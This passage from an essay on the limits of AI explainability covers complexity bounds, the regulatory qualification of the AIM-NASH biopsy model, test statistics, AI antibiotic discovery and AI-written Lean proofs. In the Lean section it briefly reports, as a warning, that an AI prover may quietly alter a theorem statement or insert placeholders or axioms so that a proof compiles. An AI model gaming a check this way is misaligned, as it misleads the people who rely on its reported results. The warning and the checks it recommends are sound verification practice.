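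Everything depends on the definitions. An explanation e of a model's response to a prompt x is *completely faithful* if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output, to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use a condition that it requires, that the explanation be short. Performance is good if the model gives a high probability Q(y | x) to the right output y. Complexity is C(y | x), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, then

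−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the output.

The inequality follows from data compression. A completely faithful explanation gives the probability of every output, and those probabilities can be used to encode y in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be much below C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that does so. If the task is complex and the model performs well, C is large and the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

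Suzuki and Wang give a model's own weights as an example of a long explanation. The weights are completely faithful, and anyone can download them for an open model. But a small model with a billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits, and a person reading day and night would get through only about 4 billion bits a year.

But the inequality doesn't show that every faithful explanation is as long as the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text can't be much greater than the text's length, because a program can produce the text by printing it. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so a 300-token answer takes about 5,000. The inequality can't require an explanation of that answer to be longer than about 5,000 bits, or a short paragraph of roughly 700 characters. For a credit decision with two possible outcomes, it requires practically nothing, but for a generated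 genome of a million letters, at two bits each, it could require an explanation the length of a short book.

A complete explanation of a large language model would surely be much longer than that paragraph. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It proves that an error-free explanation of a whole model must be as complex as the model, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves identically. Nobody can compute that length for a real model, so a much shorter equivalent might exist. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge a similar gap, since their argument assumes that no short program handles language well. They support this assumption by pointing out that nothing did before large models arrived. Rudin made the basic point informally in 2018, observing that a perfect explanation would be an equivalent model.

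Most people also ask for far less than complete faithfulness. The explanation "With an income €6,000 higher, the model would have approved this application" is short, and a lender can confirm it by running the model. It doesn't cover other applicants, so it isn't completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, but it may be all the applicant needs. The Court of Justice had already ruled that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they leave open how faithful such partial explanations can be.

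They conclude that governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. That is sensible, as long as nobody uses it to excuse false explanations. *The Limits of AI Explainability* goes further and suggests that some regulatory proposals implicitly require something mathematically impossible. This would be true of a rule that required a short explanation of everything a powerful model does. The rules on credit, medicines and medical software described so far call for explanations of particular decisions or the main factors behind them, which neither proof rules out.

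### Use as evidence for regulators

No regulator appears to have accepted autoencoder features or attribution graphs as evidence about a model. The draft European rule on medicine manufacturing refers to older methods such as SHAP. The FDA recommends a plain-language description for software that advises doctors, and a list of features with machine-written labels would hardly count as one.

The methods could still help a developer choose tests that provide another kind of evidence. In the apixaban example, suppose the developer found a feature that was active on earlier doctors' plans and strongly affected the advice. The developer could then test whether altering those plans in the records changed the advice. An inspector could repeat that test without trusting the feature's label or understanding autoencoders.

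## A liver biopsy model accepted on test results

European and American drug regulators have accepted one opaque model largely because of its test results. AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) lets any drug company use the model for a stated purpose in these trials. The FDA (2025) qualified it as the agency's first AI tool for drug development on December 8, 2025, after PathAI sent a letter of intent in April 2020.

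### What the model does

A pathologist grades each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells; 0 to 2) and fibrosis (scarring; 0 to 4). The first three grades add up to an activity score. Trials typically admit patients who score at least 4, with at least one point for each of those three features. After treatment, a second biopsy shows whether the grades have improved, and a one-point drop in the fibrosis grade can count as a success for the drug.

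Pathologists often disagree about these grades. In one of PathAI's studies, two pathologists who read the same slide agreed on the fat grade 70% of the time and on the inflammation grade only 45% of the time.

AIM-NASH works in two stages. First, convolutional networks label each pixel of the scanned slide, for instance as fat or as fibrosis. They learned this from 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second set of networks then turns the layout of the labelled areas into the four grades. These networks learned from grades that ten pathologists had given, and because some people grade more harshly than others, training gave each pathologist a personal correction:

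grade from pathologist j = model's estimate + b_j

In use, the model leaves out b_j and reports only its own estimate. This removes the differences between the ten pathologists, but not any habit they all share.

### The comparison with pathologists

There is no blood test or instrument that gives the true grade, so PathAI used a panel as the reference standard. Two expert pathologists read each slide, and a third settled disagreements. PathAI then measured how well other readers agreed with the panel, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

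κ = 1 − (average distance between the two readers' grades) / (average distance expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and a disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as one.

The main study included 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials, none of which had been used to train the model. Eight pathologists read slides without the model, and six read slides with it. PathAI had to show that the assisted readings were at most 0.1 worse than the unassisted ones.

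| Agreement with the panel (κ) | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Assisted reading passed on all four features. It was clearly better for inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most, and about the same for fat and fibrosis.

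Even the improved figure for inflammation shows only moderate agreement, and it is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model's errors, because expert panels also disagree with each other. In an earlier study by other researchers, two panels of three experts reached a kappa of 0.46 for inflammation. EMA also asked why agreement on fibrosis was lower than the 0.75 and 0.84 that two older studies had reported among pathologists. A third study had found 0.48. PathAI replied that the studies had used different slides and methods, and EMA accepted that such comparisons need caution.

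The test set contained few mild cases. Only 0.8% of the biopsies had no inflammation, and 0.9% had no fibrosis. Assisted reading scored 0.042 lower than unassisted reading at judging whether a patient had little or no fibrosis (stages 0 and 1). The 95% interval ran from −0.129 to 0.036, so a loss of more than 0.1 remained possible. The model also seemed worse at recognising stage 1, but EMA could not tell whether this was due to chance.

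PathAI also had the model rescore five completed drug trials without a pathologist's review. In one, the drug's benefit was statistically significant with the model's grades but not with the pathologists'. In another, the lower doses of the drug looked less effective than with the original grades. EMA found this reassuring because the changes went in both directions. But the trials can't show which grades were more accurate, and a clearer difference between drug and placebo doesn't prove that the grading was better.

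### The pathologist's role

Under the agreed terms, a pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other diseases and accept or reject each of the four grades. *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the same arrangement under the FDA's qualification.

The last two columns of the table are almost identical, which suggests that this review did little to correct the grades. One reason is that, in the workflow PathAI proposed, a pathologist who differs from the model by one grade accepts the model's grade. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two grades or more. In the main study, differences of one grade occurred in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and differences of two in fewer than 2%.

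The rule exists because letting each pathologist change grades freely would bring back the inconsistency that the model is meant to remove. But a single fibrosis stage can decide whether a patient counts as a success for the drug, and a pathologist who sees a one-stage error is expected to let it stand. The pathologist may still catch a spoiled sample or a second disease, but the kappas for the four grades don't measure how well pathologists do this.

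On 79 slides that several pathologists read with the model, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.906 to 1. This agreement means little for the same reason, since people who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong.

### What the assessment required by way of explanation

AIM-NASH can show its pixel labels as a coloured overlay on the slide. This is a better explanation than the heat maps on chest X-rays, which are later reconstructions of what the network may have used, because the model's second stage works directly from the labels. The overlay doesn't show how the second stage got from the labels to fibrosis stage 3 instead of stage 2.

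PathAI tested whether the colours fell on the right tissue. Three pathologists examined 160 small frames for each feature, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate had to be above 85%. Ballooning missed this target in the test for overlooked tissue, with a success rate of 87% (95% interval 83.3% to 91.3%). EMA said the study had formally failed but accepted the tool anyway, because pathologists also disagree about ballooning and the overlay is only an aid that they can switch off. The pathologists most often rated the overlay's usefulness as neutral.

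The agreed terms of use do not require AIM-NASH to provide a reason for a grade. A wrong overlay was tolerable because the evidence for the model was its agreement with the panel.

The qualification covers only one locked version of the model and slides from one type of scanner, the Aperio AT2. Drug companies must report even minor changes to the model when they apply to sell a drug tested with it, and major changes may require a new qualification.

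The tests support restricting the model to one scanner type. When PathAI ran the model five times on the same images, the grades were identical. When three sites scanned the same slides on their own Aperio AT2 scanners, the grades matched only 85–91% of the time, depending on the feature. The model was still far more consistent than the pathologists. But the results show that repeatability on identical inputs, which draft Annex 22 would require, is little evidence of consistency on inputs that only look identical to a person.

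### The FDA's draft on credibility

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year, turns this kind of assessment into a general procedure. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. Like other FDA guidance, it would not be binding even in final form. A company would take seven steps:

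1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence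 and makes the risk medium. The FDA expects stricter performance targets and more detail when the risk is higher.

The draft acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Its remedy is "methodological transparency", which means the company describes in its submission how it developed the model. The company would report the model's inputs, architecture, training data and test results, with confidence intervals, but would not have to explain individual outputs. If the evidence were too weak, the company could add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or give up using it for that purpose.

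A human reviewer can lower the assessed risk only to the extent that the reviewer influences the decision. The draft recommends testing the person and the model together when a person is part of the process, and PathAI did this. AIM-NASH is meant only to assist a pathologist, but in PathAI's results the pathologists nearly always accepted its grades, so a company should also report how the model performs alone.

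In January 2026, the two agencies published joint principles for AI in drug development. The principles also call for a clear context of use, testing proportionate to risk, and attention to the model throughout its life.

### Trust without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium has long stabilised patients' moods although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs worked, but plausible medical theories have often been wrong. London concluded that accuracy in a defined task should matter more than whether anyone can explain the system.

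Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had made a more general argument in 2018, responding to the problem of essential opacity that Humphreys raised for computer simulations. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, a person can be justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if the person can't follow the process. They name four grounds for calling a process reliable: verification and validation, robustness under changed assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

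AIM-NASH has some support of each kind, including the tests against the panel, the repeated scans and the rescored trials. But the argument fits simulations better than neural networks. A simulation of airflow solves equations that physicists have tested independently, and verification checks that the program solves them correctly. Nobody has equations for grading a liver, so trust in AIM-NASH depends almost entirely on comparing its outputs with people's judgements.

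One objection is that good test results can hide rare or unusual failures. Aspirin's history also shows this. Around 1980, after generations of apparently safe use, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Scientists had by then known for about a decade how aspirin relieves pain, but that knowledge had not revealed the danger, so the example does not show that an explanation would have helped. Explanations have been more useful for detecting shortcut learning, where a heat map can reveal a cue that every test image happens to share.

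A greater problem for London's comparison is that conditions change. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's input depends on the stain, the scanner and the age of the slide. In one trial, PathAI blamed old and faded slides for weaker reproducibility on fibrosis. Someone who understood the model could predict which changes matter. Otherwise, the company has to test each change, and it can only test the ones it thinks of. EMA adds that a model's performance can decline over time at an unknown pace, and that there is no satisfactory way to manage this yet.

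A trial might turn a patient away because the model found no ballooning in her biopsy. Telling her that the model agrees with experts fairly well on average doesn't answer her question about her own liver. A pathologist could show her doctor the slide and explain why certain cells don't count as ballooned. This would justify the grade without explaining the model, so checkable evidence may satisfy her claim. But the trial would need someone who will look at the slide again and can overrule the model by a single grade.

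### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out a failure rate much above 0.3%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

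The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If 0.8% of the 1,000 biopsies have no inflammation, as in PathAI's main study, the test includes only eight such biopsies. Success on all eight is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% on biopsies of this kind. In a trial that recruited mostly patients with mild disease, the same model could fail on far more than 0.3% of cases.

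The tests must also be independent. If the 1,000 slides came from 50 patients, and the model tended to get all of a patient's slides right or all of them wrong, the evidence would be closer to 50 tests than to 1,000, and the bound would be about 6%. This concern is realistic because one of the trials in PathAI's study supplied 284 biopsies from 154 patients.

A company can address both problems by collecting more mild cases, reporting results for each group and counting patients instead of slides. But it can't take these steps for a group that nobody has thought to separate.

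### Why generative models are harder to test

AIM-NASH can give only 240 combinations of grades (4 × 4 × 3 × 5), and a panel can grade biopsies on the same scales for comparison. A hospital might instead want a language model to read the patient's file and write the whole biopsy report.

A random sample of 1,000 files gives the same bound however large the collection it comes from, but the hospital has to know what to sample from. Doctors will paste in letters, add questions and find unplanned uses, so last year's files may not resemble next year's. A narrow context of use helps, for example one that allows only a fixed set of documents and a single task. Because the model generates its output by random sampling, results for the same file can vary, so the hospital would also have to test some files many times.

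Someone also has to decide whether each report is a failure. There are many acceptable ways to write one, and a report can be wrong through a false statement, a misleading emphasis or an omission. Expert readers are expensive and disagree, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and the grader catches 80% of the bad reports but also flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 16 bad reports and 49 good ones, 65 in all. If the hospital knows the grader's error rates, it can recover the true figure:

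failure rate = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

But if it believes the grader flags 6% of good reports instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.7%. A mistake of one percentage point about the grader makes the model look three times as safe. The correction also assumes that the grader's errors are spread evenly. If the grader never flags a missing diagnosis, perhaps because it misses the same things as the model, no number of tests will reveal that failure.

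Finally, the result applies only to the version of the model and the set of instructions that were tested. EMA was able to tie its qualification of AIM-NASH to a locked version, but a hospital that uses a vendor's online service would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model, with experts checking at least some of the grader's verdicts. Staff could save work by reusing the old files, but once they have adjusted the instructions until the model does well on those files, testing on them no longer shows how it will do on new ones.

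## Antibiotics and proofs produced by opaque models

Some outputs of opaque models can be tested directly, unlike a biopsy grade, which has no true value to compare it with. If a network predicts that a molecule kills bacteria, a chemist can test the prediction by adding the molecule to a dish of bacteria. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on growth measurements for 2,335 compounds and used it to identify halicin, an antibiotic unlike the known ones. They didn't need to know why the network had picked it. Mathematics has an even stricter test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

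### Finding the active part of a molecule

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Wong and colleagues wanted explanations because they were looking for a structural class of antibiotics rather than a single molecule. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, and how much the compounds harmed human cells. They then trained graph neural networks on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds, according to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

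A graph neural network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. It represents each atom by a list of numbers, which it updates several times using the numbers of the neighbouring atoms, and then combines the lists into one score. For each molecule with a high activity score and a low toxicity score, the researchers searched for a *rationale*, a smaller connected part that the network still scored highly when it received that part alone. If s is the network's score, M the molecule and t a threshold, the search looks for a part R of M such that

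s(R) ≥ t, with R below a size limit

The software removes atoms and rings from the edge of the molecule, rescores what is left, and spends more time on promising sequences of removals. If a molecule scores 0.60 and removing a particular ring lowers the score to 0.04, that ring is probably part of the rationale, whereas a side chain whose removal lowers it only to 0.55 probably isn't.

Molecules that share a rationale form a candidate class. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that those active against *S. aureus* were more common in the candidate classes. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

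*Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* concludes that models in drug discovery can be interpretable, which is true in a limited sense. The software finds a rationale, which is part of a molecule, by running the network, so the rationale reliably shows that this part is enough for a high score. It doesn't show that the part is necessary, since another part of the same molecule might also score highly. The fragment may also be unlike the complete molecules in the training data, which makes its score less trustworthy. And a rationale doesn't show what the fragment does to a bacterium. Wong and colleagues needed separate experiments, which suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane.

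### Designing new molecules

In a 2025 *Cell* study, Krishnan and colleagues at MIT used generative models to design antibiotics instead of searching existing collections of molecules. One method starts with a molecule and repeatedly adds, replaces or removes small groups of atoms. Another, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress molecules into short lists of numbers and turn such lists back into molecules, so it can generate new molecules from new lists. Separate networks then score the molecules for predicted activity.

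For gonorrhoea, the researchers chose a promising fragment and generated about 7 million molecules that contained it. They narrowed these to 80 but could obtain only two from chemical suppliers. One of the two, NG1, killed the bacteria. For *S. aureus*, they generated about 29 million molecules without a starting fragment and filtered them to about 90. They made and tested 22, and six were active. The best of these, DN1, cleared an MRSA skin infection in mice.

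Seven of the 24 molecules were therefore active, a high rate for new antibiotics. This rate can't be credited to the generative models alone, because the scoring networks, other filters and the chemists' judgement also helped to choose the 24. The experiments partly explained how the drugs work. NG1 appears to interfere with LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane, and DN1 seems to disrupt membranes more broadly. The experiments did not explain why the models had generated these molecules or scored them highly, but the drugs' effects, including the recovery of the mice given DN1, didn't depend on knowing that.

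### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that three separate checks are needed before a rationale can be read as a discovery about nature, for example that a certain ring kills bacteria. They argue that explanation methods offer at most two of these checks.

Let f be the real relation between a molecule and its effect, h the trained network and g the explanation. A reliability check compares the outputs of h with those of f, and a faithfulness check compares g with h. The claim about the ring is about how f works, so it also needs a check that h reaches its outputs the way nature does. Better predictions and more accurate explanations help only with the first two checks. Oh and Jin apply this to mechanistic interpretability too, since a more detailed account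 of a network's circuits is still an account of the network.

The COVID-19 detectors that relied on shortcuts in chest X-rays illustrate the problem. Swapping the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps that highlighted the markers correctly showed what the detectors were using. Testing on data from new hospitals exposed the fault, because the markers there no longer went with the diagnosis and the detectors lost about half their performance.

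Testing would not expose a shortcut that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest the patient's position during the X-ray as a possible example, because it had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the original study's datasets. If sick patients always lay one way and healthy patients another, a network that detects lung disease and one that detects positioning would give the same predictions at every hospital. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but researchers would never find such a patient, however much data they collected. They would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position.

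The same thing could happen with antibiotics. Suppose that every molecule in a library with a certain ring also has a greasy tail, and that the tail, not the ring, damages the bacterial membrane. A network might learn to predict antibiotic activity from the ring. Its predictions would be accurate for molecules with both parts, and a faithful explanation would show that they were based on the ring. But if a chemist made a molecule with the ring and without the tail, the bacteria would survive.

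Oh and Jin go further and imagine a model that matches nature on every possible input. Another model could match nature just as well while working differently inside, as the small networks with several valid circuits showed. A scientist with only a perfect record and a perfect explanation couldn't tell which of the two models she had.

That seems right for what happens inside a bacterium, but too strong for some other claims. Oh and Jin count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a network were right about every molecule, including the one without the ring, comparing its predictions for the two molecules would show whether the ring mattered. This works because a molecule's structure causes its effects. It would not work for an X-ray, because the pixels are effects of disease and changing them does nothing to the patient. Real networks are wrong about some molecules,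 though, so a chemist would still have to make the altered one.

A scientist could instead build causal assumptions into the model so that it can represent only mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that this can rule out shortcuts such as positioning, but they argue that the knowledge then comes from the scientist who chose the assumptions, not from the model.

Evidence from outside the model closes the gap. Oh and Jin mention independent theory, systems whose workings are already known, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. For an antibiotic, chemists can make close variants of the molecule and see which changes destroy its activity. Microbiologists can grow bacteria in low doses of the drug until some become resistant, then look for the mutated gene, which often points to the drug's target. Oh and Jin leave open how much of this evidence is enough.

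### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2020 that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is a greater obstacle to learning from such models than opacity. She contrasted a network that classifies skin lesions with one that supposedly infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both are opaque, but the first can add to our understanding in a way the second can't. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease, while the research behind the second network has little comparable support.

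Sullivan is more hopeful than Oh and Jin, but their views overlap. She thinks a scientist can learn from a network without seeing inside it, given enough outside evidence, and they think seeing inside it would not remove the need for that evidence. Oh and Jin describe her as holding that networks can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which give a possible cause that may not be the actual one. They accept this too, if the possible cause fits existing theory or evidence, or if someone can test it. Wong's rationales meet that condition because chemists could buy compounds and test them.

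Eamon Duede (2023) distinguishes two uses of a network's output. In justification, the output is itself a reason to believe something, so it matters whether anyone can tell how the network reached it. In discovery, the output only suggests where to look, and a later experiment or proof provides the reason to believe the result. Duede thinks opacity does little harm in discovery. The antibiotic projects used networks for discovery, but the liver biopsy model is used for justification, because its grades are part of the evidence that a drug works.

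One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory, where Davies and colleagues trained a network in 2021 to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. A gradient method similar to those behind heat maps showed that the network relied mainly on three geometric quantities. This led the mathematicians to a conjecture, which they corrected after finding counterexamples and then proved. The proof doesn't use the network, so it holds whether or not the attribution was faithful.

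Duede's distinction holds for the molecules a model recommends but is less reassuring about those it rejects. Wong and colleagues tested 283 of some 12 million compounds. If their networks had wrongly given low scores to an entire class of useful antibiotics, those laboratory tests would not have revealed the error. An explanation of the low scores might have, for instance by showing that the networks penalised a harmless feature. Researchers could also test a random sample of rejected compounds, but the sample would have to be very large if only a few in a million were useful.

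### What Lean verifies

The distinction between discovery and justification is clearest when a model produces a whole proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the release does not claim to solve 722 separate problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with versions in Lean.

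Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. The author writes the theorem in a formal language with exact definitions, then supplies a proof in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on judgement or on who wrote the proof, so fluent wording doesn't help a wrong argument pass. If the kernel accepts the proof, an error in the reasoning is very unlikely, since it would require a bug in the kernel or a fault in the computer.

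A Lean file can still compile without fully proving its theorem. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing step and only gives a warning. An author can also add a new axiom that assumes the hard part. Software can find both. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), by the developer of a collection of AI-written proofs, warns newcomers not to trust an AI's Lean proof just because it compiles. It recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other programs to check the proofs against them, so that a model can't quietly change the theorem it was supposed to prove.

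### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The twin prime conjecture, which is still unproved in ordinary mathematics, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct version would be:

For every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime.

If the author forgets the words "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would still accept a proof of it, and a file named "twin primes" would contain a valid proof of the wrong statement.

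Other mistakes are less obvious. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with subtraction can mean something different in Lean than on paper. A theorem may also assume conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true whatever its conclusion. Such errors are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of open problems written in Lean, invites contributors to report and correct "misformalisations".

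Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a theorem may take ten lines and its proof ten thousand. But the reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses. Many come from Lean's shared library, where other mathematicians have used and examined them. A theorem in a specialised field may need new definitions, and an error in one can change the theorem as easily as a missing condition.

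Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For these results, an expert therefore had to check only the statements, which is much faster than checking the proofs.

### The results without a formal proof

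If the 42% refers to the 372 families, about 216 had no complete certificate. OpenAI warns that some unformalised results could contain errors. On October 7, it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Seventeen out of 722 is about 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the papers. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

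Specialists have to read an unformalised proof and look for gaps. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of an earlier set of proofs was hard to establish without expert review. Checking hundreds of papers in many fields could occupy experts for years. Human papers are checked the same way, but a referee can ask a human author what a step means and judge the answer by how well the author seems to understand it. A model will also answer, but it may argue convincingly for a false step.

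OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published results for 372 of them. This selection matters for unformalised proofs, because anyone who sorts thousands of attempts without a perfect test will probably let some convincing mistakes through. It does not affect a formal proof of the right statement, which is valid however many other attempts failed.

### Proofs that nobody understands

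Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave mathematicians unsatisfied, because many of them read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere. A Lean file can establish the theorem without explaining why it is true or offering such ideas. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study, has separate recommendations for papers "not yet understood by anybody". Traditionally, mathematicians who publish a proof understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. With a formal proof, a company can check the argument and take responsibility for it without understanding it. In August, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten earlier results, as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states, although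 the model had generated the arguments.

AGMAI asks companies to formalise proofs where possible, write them like ordinary papers and cite the sources of their ideas. It also wants them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding the results, but mathematicians to direct that work. OpenAI consulted the group and has promised to fund workshops and conferences. OpenAI published reasoning summaries for only ten families, and Leech and colleagues report that only those ten came with prompts. AGMAI did not endorse the results, and it has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

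The missing summaries matter less for a proof than for a loan or a diagnosis, because the proof already contains every reason needed to believe the theorem. A mathematician who wants to understand it can study it and look for a simpler one, without knowing anything about the network. A long, unfamiliar proof may still be hard to follow, but people have often made such proofs clearer by working on them. A summary might also show how the model found an idea, which would interest mathematicians and AI researchers. Thirty-two mathematicians who met in October reached a similar view of formal proof. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the formal libraries.

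A formal check doesn't by itself settle whether a proof is accepted. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that the formal check, done in Lean, gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

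### Which outputs can be checked without an explanation

Proofs and antibiotics can be tested without an explanation of the model that produced them, because the tests don't depend on where they came from. The same is true of a calculation that someone can repeat, or a computer program with an exact specification. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement it was given is almost certainly true. A laboratory test provides weaker evidence, since a molecule that cures mice may harm people, but further trials can check for harm without involving the model.

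Other outputs can be tested only after people have acted on them, or not at all. A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the applicants it refused would have. A doctor who follows a model's advice sees how the patient fares, but not what would have happened under another treatment. People then have to rely on the model's record in similar cases, or on evidence about the current case that they can examine themselves.

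Omissions are also hard to check, because finding a tumour missing from a report requires examining the scan again. Other outputs, such as a biopsy's inflammation grade, have no agreed right answer.

Finally, some questions can be answered only by investigating the model itself. For example, proof that a refused loan applicant would have defaulted would show that the refusal was sound, but not whether her address affected it.
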